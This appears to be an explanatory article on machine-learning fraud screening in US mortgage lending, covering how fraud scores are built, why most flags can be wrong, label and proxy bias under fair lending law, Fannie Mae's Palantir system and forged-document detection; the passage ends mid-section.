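# Machine learning fraud screening in mortgage underwriting and fair lending law

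## Mortgage fraud, automated screening and the ban on lending discrimination

Mortgage lenders in the United States use software to screen loan applications for signs of fraud. Some checks are simple, such as whether a Social Security number is valid. Others use machine learning to identify patterns that tended to go with fraud in past loans. The software usually produces a list of specific alerts and a fraud score, which ranks how likely an application is to involve fraud. An application that scores above a set threshold gets a fraud flag. The flag means that the application may contain a false statement or a forged document, and someone still has to find out whether it does.

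Fraud screening wrongly flags some honest applicants. If it does so more often for people of one race, national origin or age, the lender may be breaking federal discrimination law.

Lenders have a practical reason to rely on software because forgeries have become harder to spot by eye. Matt Seguin, who works on fraud products at the property data company Cotality, recalled a bank statement from the subprime crisis that listed a "withdrawal maid in store". No big bank would have misspelled "made", so Seguin knew it was a fake. AI has "pretty much taken that away", he said in an interview with Sexton (2026), in *Mortgage fraud risk rises again as new category takes top spot*. Cotality claims more broadly, in a report covered by Baynes (2026) in *A new category leads mortgage fraud risk gains in Q3*, that documents altered with generative AI can easily get past a human reviewer. Cotality sells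 the automated alternative, so it has an interest in saying this, but it is probably right.

### Kinds of application fraud

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee a large share of US mortgages, set many of the conditions lenders work under. *Mortgage Fraud Prevention*, a Fannie Mae page for lenders, defines mortgage fraud as a material misstatement, misrepresentation or omission that someone relies on when deciding whether to fund or buy a loan. Because the misstatement must be material, inventing $2,000 of monthly income is fraud but getting a digit wrong in a phone number is not.

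The examples below are invented, but the alerts come from descriptions by people in the industry, in Cotality (2026), Cotality's *Mortgage fraud risk rises due to high mortgage rates* (2026) and Seguin's interview with Sexton.

| Kind of fraud | Example | A pattern that can raise suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A waiter who earns $3,000 a month edits a pay stub to show $5,000 | Income that looks high for the borrower's age |
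| Employment | An applicant lists a job that ended in March as current | Pay stubs from 20 employers that all share one format |
| Occupancy | A landlord promises to live in a house that will go straight onto the rental market | The borrower already owns a more valuable home |
| Identity | Someone applies with a stolen Social Security number | An address history that does not match the credit file |
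| Undisclosed debt | An applicant leaves out the mortgage on a second property | A "first-time buyer" who appears to own real estate already |

Occupancy fraud can save a borrower money because lenders usually charge less for a loan on a home the borrower will live in. They do so because people try hardest to keep up the payments on their own home. In a newer form of identity fraud, the fraudster makes up a person, known as a synthetic identity, instead of impersonating a real one. The credit bureau TransUnion says this is increasingly common, according to *AI is making fraud cheaper and faster* (Sexton, 2026).

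Both borrowers and people in the mortgage business commit mortgage fraud. Fannie Mae's *Preventing, Detecting, and Reporting Mortgage Fraud* (2025) separates "fraud for house", where a marginal borrower misrepresents facts to get a home, from "fraud for profit", where people in the business want the loan money itself. Schemes for profit often involve several loans, and the participants can include loan officers, appraisers, brokers, builders and title companies. The difference matters for screening because the software scores applications, which are in borrowers' names. If a broker falsified the pay stub, the borrower may know nothing about it but will still have to answer questions.

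### One application's path through a lender

A hypothetical 67-year-old retired teacher owns a house in New York and wants a mortgage on a cheaper one in Florida, near their daughter. The teacher plans to live in the Florida house and sell the New York one. Everything on the application is true.

According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes many of the federal rules on consumer loans, a lender has a mortgage application under the federal disclosure rules once it receives six facts: the applicant's name, income and Social Security number, the property's address and estimated value, and the loan amount. The lender may ask for more, and at its request the teacher also sends pension statements, bank statements and tax returns.

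The lender then orders a fraud report. The teacher matches two of the alerts that Cotality saw rising in the second quarter of 2026. One flags borrowers who buy a much less valuable home than their last one, in a state where they have never lived. The other flags borrowers who claim they will live in the new home but already own a more expensive one. Both patterns can point to a disguised rental, but they also fit many retirees.

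An underwriter, the employee who decides whether the loan meets the lender's standards, now has to clear the alerts. Fannie Mae's *Understand Top Defects to Help Strengthen Loan Quality* (2026) advises loan officers to ask whether the purchase fits the borrower's current life, for instance whether they are moving from a five-bedroom house to a two-bedroom one. It advises underwriters to search tax returns and bank statements for rental income and to read the insurance policy for wording that suggests a tenant. National Mortgage Professional's *Fraud* page reported in October 2026 that Fannie Mae is also building such questions into its underwriting software, which raises them before closing.

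The flag's first effect is more paperwork, such as a letter explaining the move and perhaps a listing agreement for the New York house. If this delays the closing, the seller may turn to another buyer or the teacher's locked interest rate may expire. The underwriter might clear the file in an afternoon, or might disbelieve the occupancy claim and deny the loan. A denial obliges the lender to send an adverse action notice that gives its reasons or explains the right to ask for them. The teacher might also give up and withdraw without ever being denied.

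After a loan closes, the lender may sell it to Fannie Mae, which reviews a random sample of the loans it has bought and checks, among other things, whether the homes were listed for rent after closing. Fannie Mae tells lenders to investigate first, and to report misrepresentation or fraud within 30 days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that it occurred. FHFA's *Order on Enterprise Fraud Reporting* (2026) sets a lower threshold for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, both of which the agency regulates. They must also report "possible fraud" every month, and within one day if the impact could be significant.

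### How common mortgage fraud is

The newest public estimate, from Cotality and reported by Sexton in November, is that 1 in 112 mortgage applications (about 0.9%) showed indications of fraud risk in the third quarter of 2026. The rate was 1 in 129 in the first quarter and 1 in 119 in the second. It is much higher for investment properties (1 in 42) and multi-family homes (1 in 27). National Mortgage News' *Mortgage fraud risk rising as housing market struggles* gave rates of 1 in 106 for purchases and 1 in 142 for refinances in the second quarter of 2025. Seguin attributes the difference to purchase loans requiring more documents, which leaves more to falsify. More documents also give software more to flag as unusual, which would raise the estimate even if nobody lied.

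None of these figures measures proven fraud. Cotality builds its index from applications that passed through its own scoring product, LoanSafe FraudManager, so the estimate reflects what the software found suspicious. Cotality itself notes that "alerts are not proof of fraud", and its releases do not report how many of the suspicious applications turned out to be fraudulent. The index is therefore a poor stand-in for the base rate, the share of all applications that are fraudulent. If the scoring model overstates or understates the risk for some kind of borrower or place, the index will too. Baynes reported that New York had the highest reading of any state, 251 against a baseline of 100, but that figure does not show how much of the reading is due to fraud and how much to an unusual housing market.

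Fannie Mae's reviews are more direct evidence because a person examines the file. In a random sample of loans it acquired in the second half of 2025, the most common significant defect was misrepresentation of primary occupancy, followed by misrepresentation of income. But Fannie Mae published the ranking without the rates, the defects are "initial" findings, and the sample excludes applications that lenders stopped. Officials at both companies say fraud remains rare but is growing more sophisticated, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Inside The GSEs* (2026).

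Apartment-building loans, a separate business from home loans, are a rare case where counts of both fraud investigations and fraud findings are available. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Policies & Programs* page reported that between 2022 and 2024, Fannie Mae's open fraud investigations in that business rose from 14 to 193, while findings of fraud rose from 3 to 87. The two counts may not cover the same loans, so 87 out of 193 is not a success rate. Still, there were far fewer findings than open investigations, even though these cases had already been considered serious enough for a formal investigation.

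A much larger figure comes from TransUnion, which found that some form of fraud had targeted 47% of US consumers in three months. Sexton covered the finding under a headline about "half your borrowers". The survey counts phishing emails and scam texts, so its result has almost nothing to do with how many mortgage applications are false.

### The two federal discrimination laws

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination in selling, renting and financing homes. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, lists the prohibited grounds as race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status (mainly, having children) and national origin. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction, for every kind of credit. Its prohibited grounds include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public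 assistance. Regulation B contains the detailed rules under ECOA. The Federal Reserve used to write them, but Congress transferred most of that job to the CFPB in 2011, and the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011) put the transfer into effect.

A mortgage falls under both laws, but only ECOA prohibits age discrimination. ECOA would therefore be the relevant law if a fraud tool kept flagging downsizing retirees like the teacher.

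Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected trait. Suppose two applicants trigger the same income alert. The underwriter clears one by phoning the employer but demands two more years of tax returns from the other, who was born in Nigeria, because the underwriter believes that forged papers are common among Nigerians. This is disparate treatment even without hostility, because the underwriter applied a different standard based on national origin.

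Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group and either lacks sufficient justification or has a less harmful alternative. Suppose the software flags any application whose bank statements show several recent deposits from other people. The rule ignores national origin, but it might flag many immigrant families who pool relatives' savings for a down payment. If asking for a signed gift letter would catch the same fraud while flagging fewer of those families, it would be a "less discriminatory alternative", and keeping the original rule could be unlawful.

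The line between disparate treatment and disparate impact is not always clear. A lender that picked the deposit rule to screen out immigrants would be using it as a proxy, a neutral-looking input that stands in for a protected trait. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* explains that the CFPB still treats such proxies as disparate treatment, even though its 2026 rewrite removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development group are challenging that removal in court, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The rewrite does not affect disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, and in August HUD (2026) was still only proposing to delete its own rule on the subject.

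A lender can violate ECOA through the way it checks applicants for fraud, whatever it decides about the loan. Regulation B defines a credit transaction as "every aspect of an applicant's dealings with a creditor" about an application or an existing loan, and the examples in the definition include "information requirements" and "investigation procedures". On any ordinary reading, a fraud review is an investigation procedure and a demand for extra pay stubs is an information requirement. This makes it hard for a lender to argue that looking for fraud is not a lending decision, or that a flagged applicant who eventually gets the loan has lost nothing the law protects. The definition appears in the Federal Reserve's version of the rule in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. A September 2026 copy of the CFPB's version on Lexaris, a legislation database, has the same wording,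 so the rewrite did not change the definition.

Under the CFPB's official commentary, the law covers a lender's evaluation of applicants whether a person or a scoring system makes the judgment.

### What mistakes cost, and who pays

Missed fraud is expensive. Two men were sentenced for giving lenders false information that let buyers qualify for 18 Baltimore home loans they could not afford. Sixteen of the loans defaulted, and Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and some of the lenders lost about $1.2 million, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSE Roundup*. In one recent half-year, investigations by the housing finance inspector general (FHFA-OIG) contributed to about $87.7 million in restitution, fines, forfeitures and the like, according to its *Thirty-First Semiannual Report*. That total covers more than false applications.

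A lender's immediate fear is that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac will require it to repurchase a faulty loan, which both companies have become quicker to do. Financial Services Perspectives (2025), a law blog, cites an Urban Institute finding that loans made in 2018–22 led to more repurchases in their first few years than loans made in 2005–08, the loans behind the financial crisis. In April 2025 the companies' regulator, William Pulte, said they were looking at ways to "recall" loans that borrowers had obtained fraudulently.

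Wrongly suspecting honest applicants also causes losses, though smaller and less visible ones, such as a lost house, a higher interest rate or a month of anxious letters. Because fraud is rare, there can be many of these mistakes. Suppose the true fraud rate were 1 in 112 applications, and a tool caught every fraudulent application while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 applications, it would flag about 89 fraudulent ones and 198 honest ones, so more than two thirds of those flagged would be honest.

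A lender can reduce that number by raising the threshold, but some fraud will then get through. It has little financial reason to do so, because if the tool misses a forgery, the lender may have to buy back the whole loan. If the tool drives away an honest borrower, the lender loses the profit on one mortgage and probably never learns of the mistake. Discrimination law gives it a reason to drive away fewer honest borrowers, but only where the mistakes fall unevenly on a protected group.

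## Fraud scores for loan applications and Fannie Mae's Palantir system

Lenders mostly buy their fraud scores from outside companies. A score measures how much a new application resembles past applications that someone marked as fraudulent, so its quality depends heavily on who did the marking and why. In May 2025, Fannie Mae, which buys loans after lenders have made them, announced a partnership with the data analysis company Palantir to add a different kind of tool, one that searches across many loans for suspicious patterns.

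### Building a fraud score

LoanSafe is one of the better-documented commercial products. It comes from Cotality, the company behind the fraud index in the previous section. Cotality was called CoreLogic until 2025, so its older material uses that name.

Fraud scores are built from a pool of past applications contributed by lenders. In its 2024 brochure *Get ready to streamline your risk assessment process*, CoreLogic put the pool at over 100 million applications and described adding hundreds of data points to the records. The result is roughly a spreadsheet with one row per application and one column per input. Some inputs come from the form, such as income and employer. Others come from comparing the form with outside records, such as whether the address matches the credit file or how much cheaper the new home is than the old one.

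The spreadsheet also needs a label column recording whether each application involved fraud. CoreLogic tags "suspect fraud" as people identify it, sometimes long after the loan has closed.

A training algorithm then looks for combinations of inputs that tend to occur with the fraud label. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the label appeared on 0.9% of all past applications but on 4% of those where an older owner bought a much cheaper house in a new state. The algorithm would raise the score of any new application that fit this pattern, including that of the retired teacher moving to Florida. Real models weigh many inputs together, so a cheaper house might matter a lot in a town full of rentals and hardly at all elsewhere. Engineers normally test the model on past applications kept out of the training data.

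On its *LoanSafe* product page, Cotality describes its model's scores as showing the relative likelihood of fraud, so a score of 900 does not mean a 90% chance of fraud. CoreLogic gave "over 900" as its example of a high score when it launched an add-on to LoanSafe. The scale runs the opposite way in LexisNexis' *FraudPoint Score with Red Flags Rule Report Search*, a general product for screening applications, where 300 is the highest risk and 999 the lowest.

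The lender chooses the threshold, and an underwriter reviews the flagged applications and clears the alerts. *CoreLogic Upgrades Its Fraud Management Solutions* (National Mortgage Professional, 2015) reports that LoanSafe has let underwriters record how they cleared alerts since 2015, and that risk managers can set their own requirements for these records. The records could show how often alerts led to no finding of fraud, which would be very useful to outsiders evaluating the product.

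Cotality does not publish that figure, and its LoanSafe materials do not give a false positive rate, a full list of inputs, the standard for tagging an application as suspect, or any comparison between racial, ethnic or age groups. Its main performance claim is that about 60% of the loans involving fraud fall in the top 10% of scores. Cotality also reports that 94% of users agreed that LoanSafe helps them identify the riskiest loans, but a survey of lenders cannot measure how many honest applicants they sent for review.

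### Why most flags can be wrong

The example in the previous section assumed a tool that caught every fraud. In a more realistic example, also invented, a lender receives 10,000 applications, 100 (1%) of them fraudulent. Its tool catches 80% of the fraud and has a false positive rate of 5%, so it flags 80 fraudulent applications and 495 honest ones (5% of 9,900). The precision is 80 out of 575, or about 14%, which means roughly six out of seven flagged applicants told the truth. The tool misses the other 20 fraudulent applications.

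This can happen with a fairly good model, because there are 99 honest applicants for every fraudster.

The lender can change the balance by moving the threshold. Using the same 10,000 applications, and again with invented numbers:

| Threshold | Fraudulent applications flagged | Honest applications flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 (1%) | 34% |
| Middle | 80 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 (5%) | 14% |
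| Low | 95 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 (20%) | 5% |

Precision also depends on how common fraud is. If fraud were as common in investment property loans as Cotality estimates (1 in 42), the same model would have a precision of about 28% at the middle threshold. A vendor that measured precision on investors' loans would therefore overstate to lenders how precise the model is on loans to ordinary home buyers.

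By the same arithmetic, Cotality's 60% claim means that a lender reviewing the top-scoring tenth of its 10,000 applications would open 1,000 files and find 60 of the 100 frauds. The other 940 files, or 94%, would be honest. If the lender reviewed only the very highest scores, the share of honest files would presumably be smaller, but Cotality does not say by how much.

The 60% figure may be too high, because it counts only frauds that somebody discovered. If reviewers mostly opened files with high scores, they would have found most of the known fraud there even if the score predicted fraud poorly. Frauds discovered without using the score, such as through random audits, would give a fairer test. Cotality does not say how many of its cases are of that kind.

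An overall error rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,900 honest applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and that the tool wrongly flags 120 of them (12%) and 375 of the other 8,900 (4.2%). The total is still 495, so the vendor could truthfully report a 5% rate even though minority applicants were almost three times as likely to face a wrongful fraud review. Researchers use several measures to detect such gaps, and all of them require results broken down by group.

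### Where the labels come from

The best labels come from investigations, such as the reviews of Fannie Mae's random sample of purchased loans. Random selection gives every purchased loan the same chance of review, regardless of prior suspicion. But the reviewers never see applications that lenders rejected as suspicious, so they cannot discover that any of those were honest.

Criminal and civil cases give stronger proof, but there are very few of them. The housing regulator FHFA can bar people from doing business with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after a conviction or sanction for lending-related fraud. *Pulte, FHFA fraud crackdown heightens counterparty vetting risks* (Martinez, 2026) reports that FHFA had barred 51 people by early September, the most in any calendar year. That is a tiny number of examples compared with 100 million applications, and more may become harder to get. *FHFA OIG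 says budget cuts will eliminate criminal probes* (Martinez, 2026) reports that a top official at FHFA's inspector general said the cuts would essentially end the office's enforcement work.

A much easier label to obtain is early payment default, which means that a borrower stops paying soon after getting the loan. The idea is that someone who really earned the stated income should be able to make the first few payments. Every loan has a payment record, so this label requires no investigation. First American Data & Analytics' *New Techniques and Technologies Needed to Address Purchase Fraud-for-Housing Risk* lists early payment default among the risks that the company's competing mortgage score measures, along with income, employment and synthetic identity. This does not establish that the company counts defaults as fraud.

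A vendor that counted early defaults as fraud would mislabel some honest borrowers. Someone who loses a job in the second month can also default early, especially if the down payment used up their savings. Black and Hispanic households in the United States have far less wealth on average than white households, so they are more likely to be mislabeled this way. The model would learn to treat a lack of savings as a sign of fraud.

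Even a model trained on careful investigations can be wrong about where fraud occurs, because investigators confirm fraud only in the files they review. For example, two counties, Alder and Birch, might each have 10,000 past loans and 100 frauds. After a scandal involving an Alder broker, reviewers checked 2,000 files there and found 20 frauds, but checked only 200 in Birch and found 2. If every unreviewed loan is labeled "not fraud", Alder appears to have ten times as much fraud as Birch, although the true rates are the same. A model trained on these labels sends more Alder files to reviewers, who then find more fraud there because they check more files. If Alder is also mostly Hispanic, the model is using county as a proxy for ethnicity.

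A vendor can reduce this problem by training only on reviewed files, which makes the rate 1% in both counties (20 out of 2,000 and 2 out of 200). This works if the reviewers picked files within each county roughly at random, but if they picked the ones that looked suspicious, the model still learns their idea of what looks suspicious. Cotality does not disclose how it treats applications that nobody reviewed.

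Training a model on fraud labels can also spread one underwriter's prejudice to other lenders. Suppose the underwriter from the previous section, who thinks that forged papers are common among Nigerians, tags several honest Nigerian applicants as suspected fraud. The applicants give up and borrow elsewhere, so nobody establishes that their papers were real. Even without receiving anyone's national origin, a model trained on the tags might learn to associate certain employers, banks or neighborhoods with fraud. It would then raise the fraud scores of other Nigerians, including at lenders whose own underwriters have no such prejudice.

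Whether this happens in LoanSafe depends on what the tags mean, and the company's wording varies. CoreLogic's brochure calls them "suspect fraud", which could include an underwriter's hunch, while Cotality's product page refers to "known fraud outcomes", which sounds more like confirmed findings. It also depends on whether anyone removes a tag after the applicant proves their case, which neither text covers. Cotality has a commercial reason to clean up its data, since lenders dislike wasting time on useless alerts, but this does little to correct mistakes that lenders never notice, such as a wrong tag on an applicant who withdrew.

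### Inputs that may act as proxies

Some inputs that predict fraud also pick out immigrants, young people or ethnic minorities. The table separates inputs that companies have described publicly from those that only seem likely. The honest people listed in the last column are a reasonable guess even for the documented inputs, because no vendor has published the breakdown.

| Input | Evidence that fraud tools use it | Honest applicants it might catch |
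|---|---|---|
| Invalid or mismatched Social Security number | Documented for mortgages (Sexton) and for applications in general (LexisNexis) | People whose number or name someone typed incorrectly |
| Address history that does not match the credit file | Documented for mortgages (Sexton) | People who move often or recently came to the country |
| Name resembling one on a watch list | Watch-list screening is documented (Cotality), but how loosely the names may match is not | People whose surname is common in their ethnic group |
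| Recently issued Social Security number | Plausible only | Immigrants who got a number as adults |
| Short credit file | Plausible only | Young adults, immigrants and people who avoid borrowing |
| Address shared with several other applicants | Plausible only | Extended families living together |

The best evidence of actual mistakes is for name matching. CoreLogic advertised a feature to eliminate "repeated false positives from watch lists", so false positives were common enough that lenders wanted a remedy. The screening covers participants in a loan, who can include professionals as well as borrowers. A false match on an honest loan officer named Mohamed Ali could therefore lead to extra checks on every file they handle.

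Removing a proxy from a fraud model is hard, as recently issued Social Security numbers show. Someone who invents a borrower needs a number with no history, so such a number is a warning sign. But an engineer who moved from India at 34 also has a recently issued number. Deleting the input would let some fraud through, and it might not help the engineer, whose short credit file gives the model much the same information. It may be better for lenders to keep the warning but resolve it quickly, for instance by checking the name and number with the Social Security Administration. If that catches as much fraud with less trouble for immigrants, it is a candidate for a less discriminatory alternative.

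Age is different because at least one documented alert seems to use it directly, by flagging income that looks high for the borrower's age. ECOA lets lenders consider age in some ways, so the alert is not automatically illegal. A 26-year-old surgeon's assistant with a large salary may still have to explain their income more than a 50-year-old who earns the same.

### Fannie Mae's Crime Detection Unit

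On May 28, 2025, Fannie Mae (2025) announced an "AI-powered Crime Detection Unit" built with Palantir. Chief executive Priscilla Almodovar said the company would search "millions of datasets" for patterns it could not previously detect. The system could reach a large share of the market, because Fannie Mae owns or guarantees about a quarter of US single-family mortgages and a fifth of loans on apartment buildings.

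At the launch, Almodovar described the test that had convinced the company, Mortgage Professional reported. Fannie Mae gave Palantir four real loan files from a case in which someone had doctored the financial statements. The same broker was involved in all four. Fannie Mae's investigators had needed 60 days to detect fraud in two of the files, and Palantir's technology needed 10 seconds.

The test shows that the software can be fast, which is valuable when investigators have a long queue. It provides almost no evidence of how often the software flags honest loans, because all four files came from a known fraud case and Almodovar did not mention any honest files mixed in with them. A program that flagged every loan would have done just as well. The time comparison is also uneven, since the 60 days of investigation probably included gathering documents and waiting for replies, while the software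 started with the files assembled.

Fannie Mae decided to begin with multifamily (apartment-building) loans, where it had seen the most fraud, according to William Pulte, FHFA's director and the chair of Fannie Mae's board. The choice is sensible given the rapid growth in multifamily investigations before 2025. Hollier (2025), in *Palantir to Power Fraud Detection Initiative at Fannie*, reported that the work would start with new multifamily loans and could expand to single-family loans and to Freddie Mac. Pulte said at the launch that they would "copy and paste" the system to Freddie Mac if it found a lot of fraud.

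The single-family version is the one that would mainly affect ordinary home buyers. Fannie Mae had made no decision on it in May 2025, but Almodovar described a goal of catching fraud before lenders deliver a loan, "as close to the consumer" as possible. A search at that stage could delay or stop a purchase, whereas a search of loans that Fannie Mae already owns happens after the buyer has the house.

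There appears to have been no public announcement since then of an extension to single-family loans or to Freddie Mac. Almodovar left the company in October 2025. In Fannie Mae's *Fourth Quarter Full Year 2025 Financial Results Webcast*, held in February 2026, acting chief executive Peter Akwaboah mentioned new tools to "strengthen fraud detection" without giving results. Fannie Mae has not published how many loans the Palantir system has flagged or how many of those flags proved correct. As of late 2026, the four-file test was still the main public evidence of how well the system works.

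In its annual report for 2025, Fannie Mae warned investors in general terms that the AI it uses to manage operational risks could produce "bias or errors" in its analysis. Fannie Mae's *Lender Letter LL-2026-04* (2026) requires lenders to disclose, on request, which AI they use and how.

### Searching across loans instead of scoring one

A fraud score rates one application by comparing it with past examples, while an anomaly search compares many loans to find ones that are unusual or suspiciously alike. Suppose the rent rolls (lists of tenants and their rents) for six apartment buildings in different cities all include the same 15 tenants. Each file could look normal and get a low score, because the fraud is visible only when the six are compared.

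Seguin's example from the previous section, in which 20 employers supposedly issued pay stubs in one format, works the same way. Commercial tools have also moved in this direction. CoreLogic's LoanSafe Explorer, the add-on mentioned above, combines fraud scores across a lender's whole business. Lenders can use it, for example, to find a loan officer whose customers get high scores far more often than colleagues' customers do.

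Anomaly detection has an advantage for fair lending because, in its pure form, it needs no fraud labels and so cannot learn an earlier underwriter's prejudice from them. Palantir's system may not rely on anomaly detection alone, though. Fannie Mae's announcement emphasized monitoring for anomalous behavior, but Mortgage Professional also reported a plan to train the AI on past mortgages, and the companies have not explained how the two relate.

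The drawback is that honest borrowers can be unusual too, and members of a minority are often statistically unusual. Consider a hypothetical broker who serves recent refugees from one country. Many clients work at the same meat-processing plant, several families share an address, and relatives lend each other money for down payments. This could look very much like a fraud ring. Because the suspicion attaches to the broker, it could delay every client's application, including those with nothing odd in their own files.

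This problem grows with the number of loans searched. A search of 10 million loans that wrongly flagged one honest loan in a thousand would produce 10,000 false leads. A large organization could work through them, but it would be tempted to prioritize them by some rule of thumb, and any bias in that rule would affect who gets investigated.

### The occupancy referrals

Pulte has publicly accused several of President Trump's political opponents of mortgage fraud, usually over which home they claimed as their main residence. In 2025 he referred New York Attorney General Letitia James, Senator Adam Schiff and Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook to the Justice Department. All three deny wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). Pulte mentioned Palantir while defending his campaign, which raises the question of whether its software found these cases.

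None of them is known to have come from it, and the public evidence mostly points elsewhere:

- **James.** Pulte sent the referral in April 2025, according to Inman's *Fannie Mae taps Palantir to detect rampant mortgage fraud* (2025). That was a month before the Palantir launch.
- **Schiff.** The search seems to have started from a name. A memo from Fannie Mae's financial crimes unit refers to a "Document Demand" by FHFA's inspector general for all loans associated with Schiff, according to Raskin (2025), a letter to Pulte from the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee.
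- **Cook.** Pulte said that a "tip" had come in and gave no details, as Powell, in *Are Pulte's "Mortgage Fraud" Investigations Legal?*, recounts. When an interviewer asked about the referral, Pulte talked about bringing in Palantir and searching Fannie Mae's loans in general, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pulte Says Cook Allegation Part of Wide Mortgage-Fraud Crackdown* (2025). The remark suggests a connection without asserting one.

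Raskin suspected that Palantir had helped and demanded all documents on the use of AI to find mortgage fraud. He cited a news report of the launch, which does not show that the software was used on these files. According to Powell, FHFA declined to tell Fortune how it researches mortgage fraud, so Raskin's suspicion remains possible but unsupported.

Pulte has answered the charge of political targeting by saying he would look at Republicans and Democrats alike. Inman's *Pulte Dismisses Claims He is 'Weaponizing' Mortgage Fraud* (2025) reports that he also claimed to make several criminal referrals a week, sometimes several a day. If so, the three famous cases are a small part of the total, and software could have flagged some of the others. Raskin says Pulte did not pursue four prominent Republicans who had also declared more than one primary residence. As with Alder and Birch, whoever picks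 the files to open largely determines where the fraud turns up.

The cases have not gone well so far. A grand jury indicted James in October 2025 over a house in Virginia that James had allegedly planned to rent out. James's lawyer produced emails telling the lender that James did not intend to live there, according to Powell. According to Kurtz (2026) in *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*, a judge threw out the indictment because the prosecutor, Lindsey Halligan, was unlawfully appointed, and two grand juries then refused to indict James again. Pulte has since sent new referrals about James, according to Bloomberg's *Pulte Makes New Fraud Allegations Against New York AG James*. In Schiff's case, the Fannie Mae memo did not accuse the senator of fraud, and Pulte apparently passed the material on before the unit finished its review, according to the Office of Rep. Min, a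 House Democrat.

How Pulte got the files is also disputed. Kurtz, a strongly critical commentator citing *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes an internal Fannie Mae investigation into whether officials had improperly ordered staff to open James's records. The administration later fired about a dozen people from the company's ethics and investigations unit. *Fired Fannie Mae investigators probed Pulte's fraud push* (Walter-Warner, 2025) reports that an FHFA spokesperson accused the newspaper's anonymous sources of "completely fabricating" their claims. Pulte denies pulling files improperly.

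Powell, a former CFPB lawyer, argues that FHFA has no general power to fight crime and that a few loan files provide no information about Fannie Mae's finances, which the agency supervises. But FHFA's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) states that the agency may refer suspected fraud to other authorities, though it also calls FHFA's current powers "indirect or limited" and asks Congress to let the agency sue suspected fraudsters itself. If Congress agreed, a flag in Fannie Mae's data could lead to a federal civil suit against a borrower without the Justice Department taking up the case.

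### Repurchase demands and overcautious lenders

For most borrowers, who will never attract the attention of FHFA's director, the pressure comes through their lender. Fannie Mae lets lenders do the underwriting and does not independently verify everything borrowers claim. In return, the lender promises in its contract that the facts about each loan are correct. A borrower's lie breaks that promise even if the lender did not know about it, so Fannie Mae can demand that the lender buy back the loan.

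The lender then owns a loan it meant to sell, and may have to sell it to another investor at a steep discount. Milliman, an actuarial firm, estimates the chance that a loan will be repurchased during its life, and clients use the estimate as a benchmark when they price defects.

A lender might have a financial reason to reject applicants who are probably honest. Suppose, for illustration, that it earns $4,000 on a typical loan and loses $45,000 on a forced repurchase. Its staff cannot resolve 100 flagged applications, but it knows from experience that 14 of them are fraudulent. If it approves all 100, it earns $344,000 on the 86 honest loans, but it loses $630,000 if Fannie Mae catches all 14 fraudulent ones. In that case it would have done better to reject all 100, including the 86 honest applicants.

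The result changes if Fannie Mae catches only half of the fraud. The lender then loses $315,000 on seven repurchases, earns another $28,000 on the seven frauds that go undetected, and comes out $57,000 ahead by approving everyone. So a better fraud search at Fannie Mae could make lenders harsher toward flagged applicants, even if the search never made a mistake, because lenders would know that a fraud they approved was more likely to lead to a repurchase.

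But lenders also have reasons to resolve a flag rather than lose the loan. A review is usually much cheaper than losing a good loan, especially if a phone call can settle the flag. Lenders also want more customers, since applications fell 11.3% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sexton. Loan officers who earn commission will argue for their borrowers. Software that checks information earlier may help too. Milliman thinks new programs that automate error-prone parts of underwriting could reduce repurchases.

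Lenders are therefore most tempted to refuse an application when checking it is slow or inconclusive. A salaried nurse can clear up a question about income in a day because the hospital will confirm it. A house cleaner with 15 private clients may have only deposits and a tax return as proof, and someone whose savings came from relatives abroad may need documents from a foreign bank. Immigrants are probably more likely to have income or savings that are hard to document, so a lender that treats every unresolved flag the same way could still turn away a larger share of them.

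## How software detects forged pay stubs and bank statements

Applicants usually prove their income and savings with pay stubs, bank statements and tax forms, which they upload as PDF files or photographs. Lenders can buy software that examines these documents for signs of alteration and raises a fraud flag when it finds one.

Underwriters may miss good forgeries when they check documents by eye. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people with underwriting or loan-processing experience to review packages of financial documents. The reviewers were not told that AI agents had altered every file, replacing the real owner's name, address and account numbers but leaving the amounts unchanged. They identified a real sign of forgery in only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%), each time from mismatched numbers, such as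 an account number that changed between two parts of one statement. In seven of these cases a reviewer also cited odd backgrounds or cropped-looking transactions, but the genuine statements looked the same.

The study was tiny, and its authors work for Scam.ai, which develops detection software. It included no genuine packages, so it cannot show how often the reviewers would have doubted honest people.

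### One altered pay stub

A hypothetical waiter in Texas, which has no state income tax, earns $3,000 a month and wants to appear to earn $5,000. The waiter opens a genuine half-month pay stub in a free PDF editor and changes two numbers, gross pay and net pay.

| Line on the stub | Genuine | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | $1,500.00 | $2,500.00 |
| Social Security tax (6.2%) | $93.00 | $93.00 |
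| Medicare tax (1.45%) | $21.75 | $21.75 |
| Federal income tax | $89.00 | $89.00 |
| Net pay | $1,296.25 | $2,296.25 |
| Gross pay this year, after 11 pay periods | $16,500.00 | $16,500.00 |

An arithmetic check can catch a forged pay stub even when gross pay minus taxes equals net pay. If the stub shows gross pay of $2,500, Social Security tax should be $155, and 11 pay periods at that rate should add up to $27,500.

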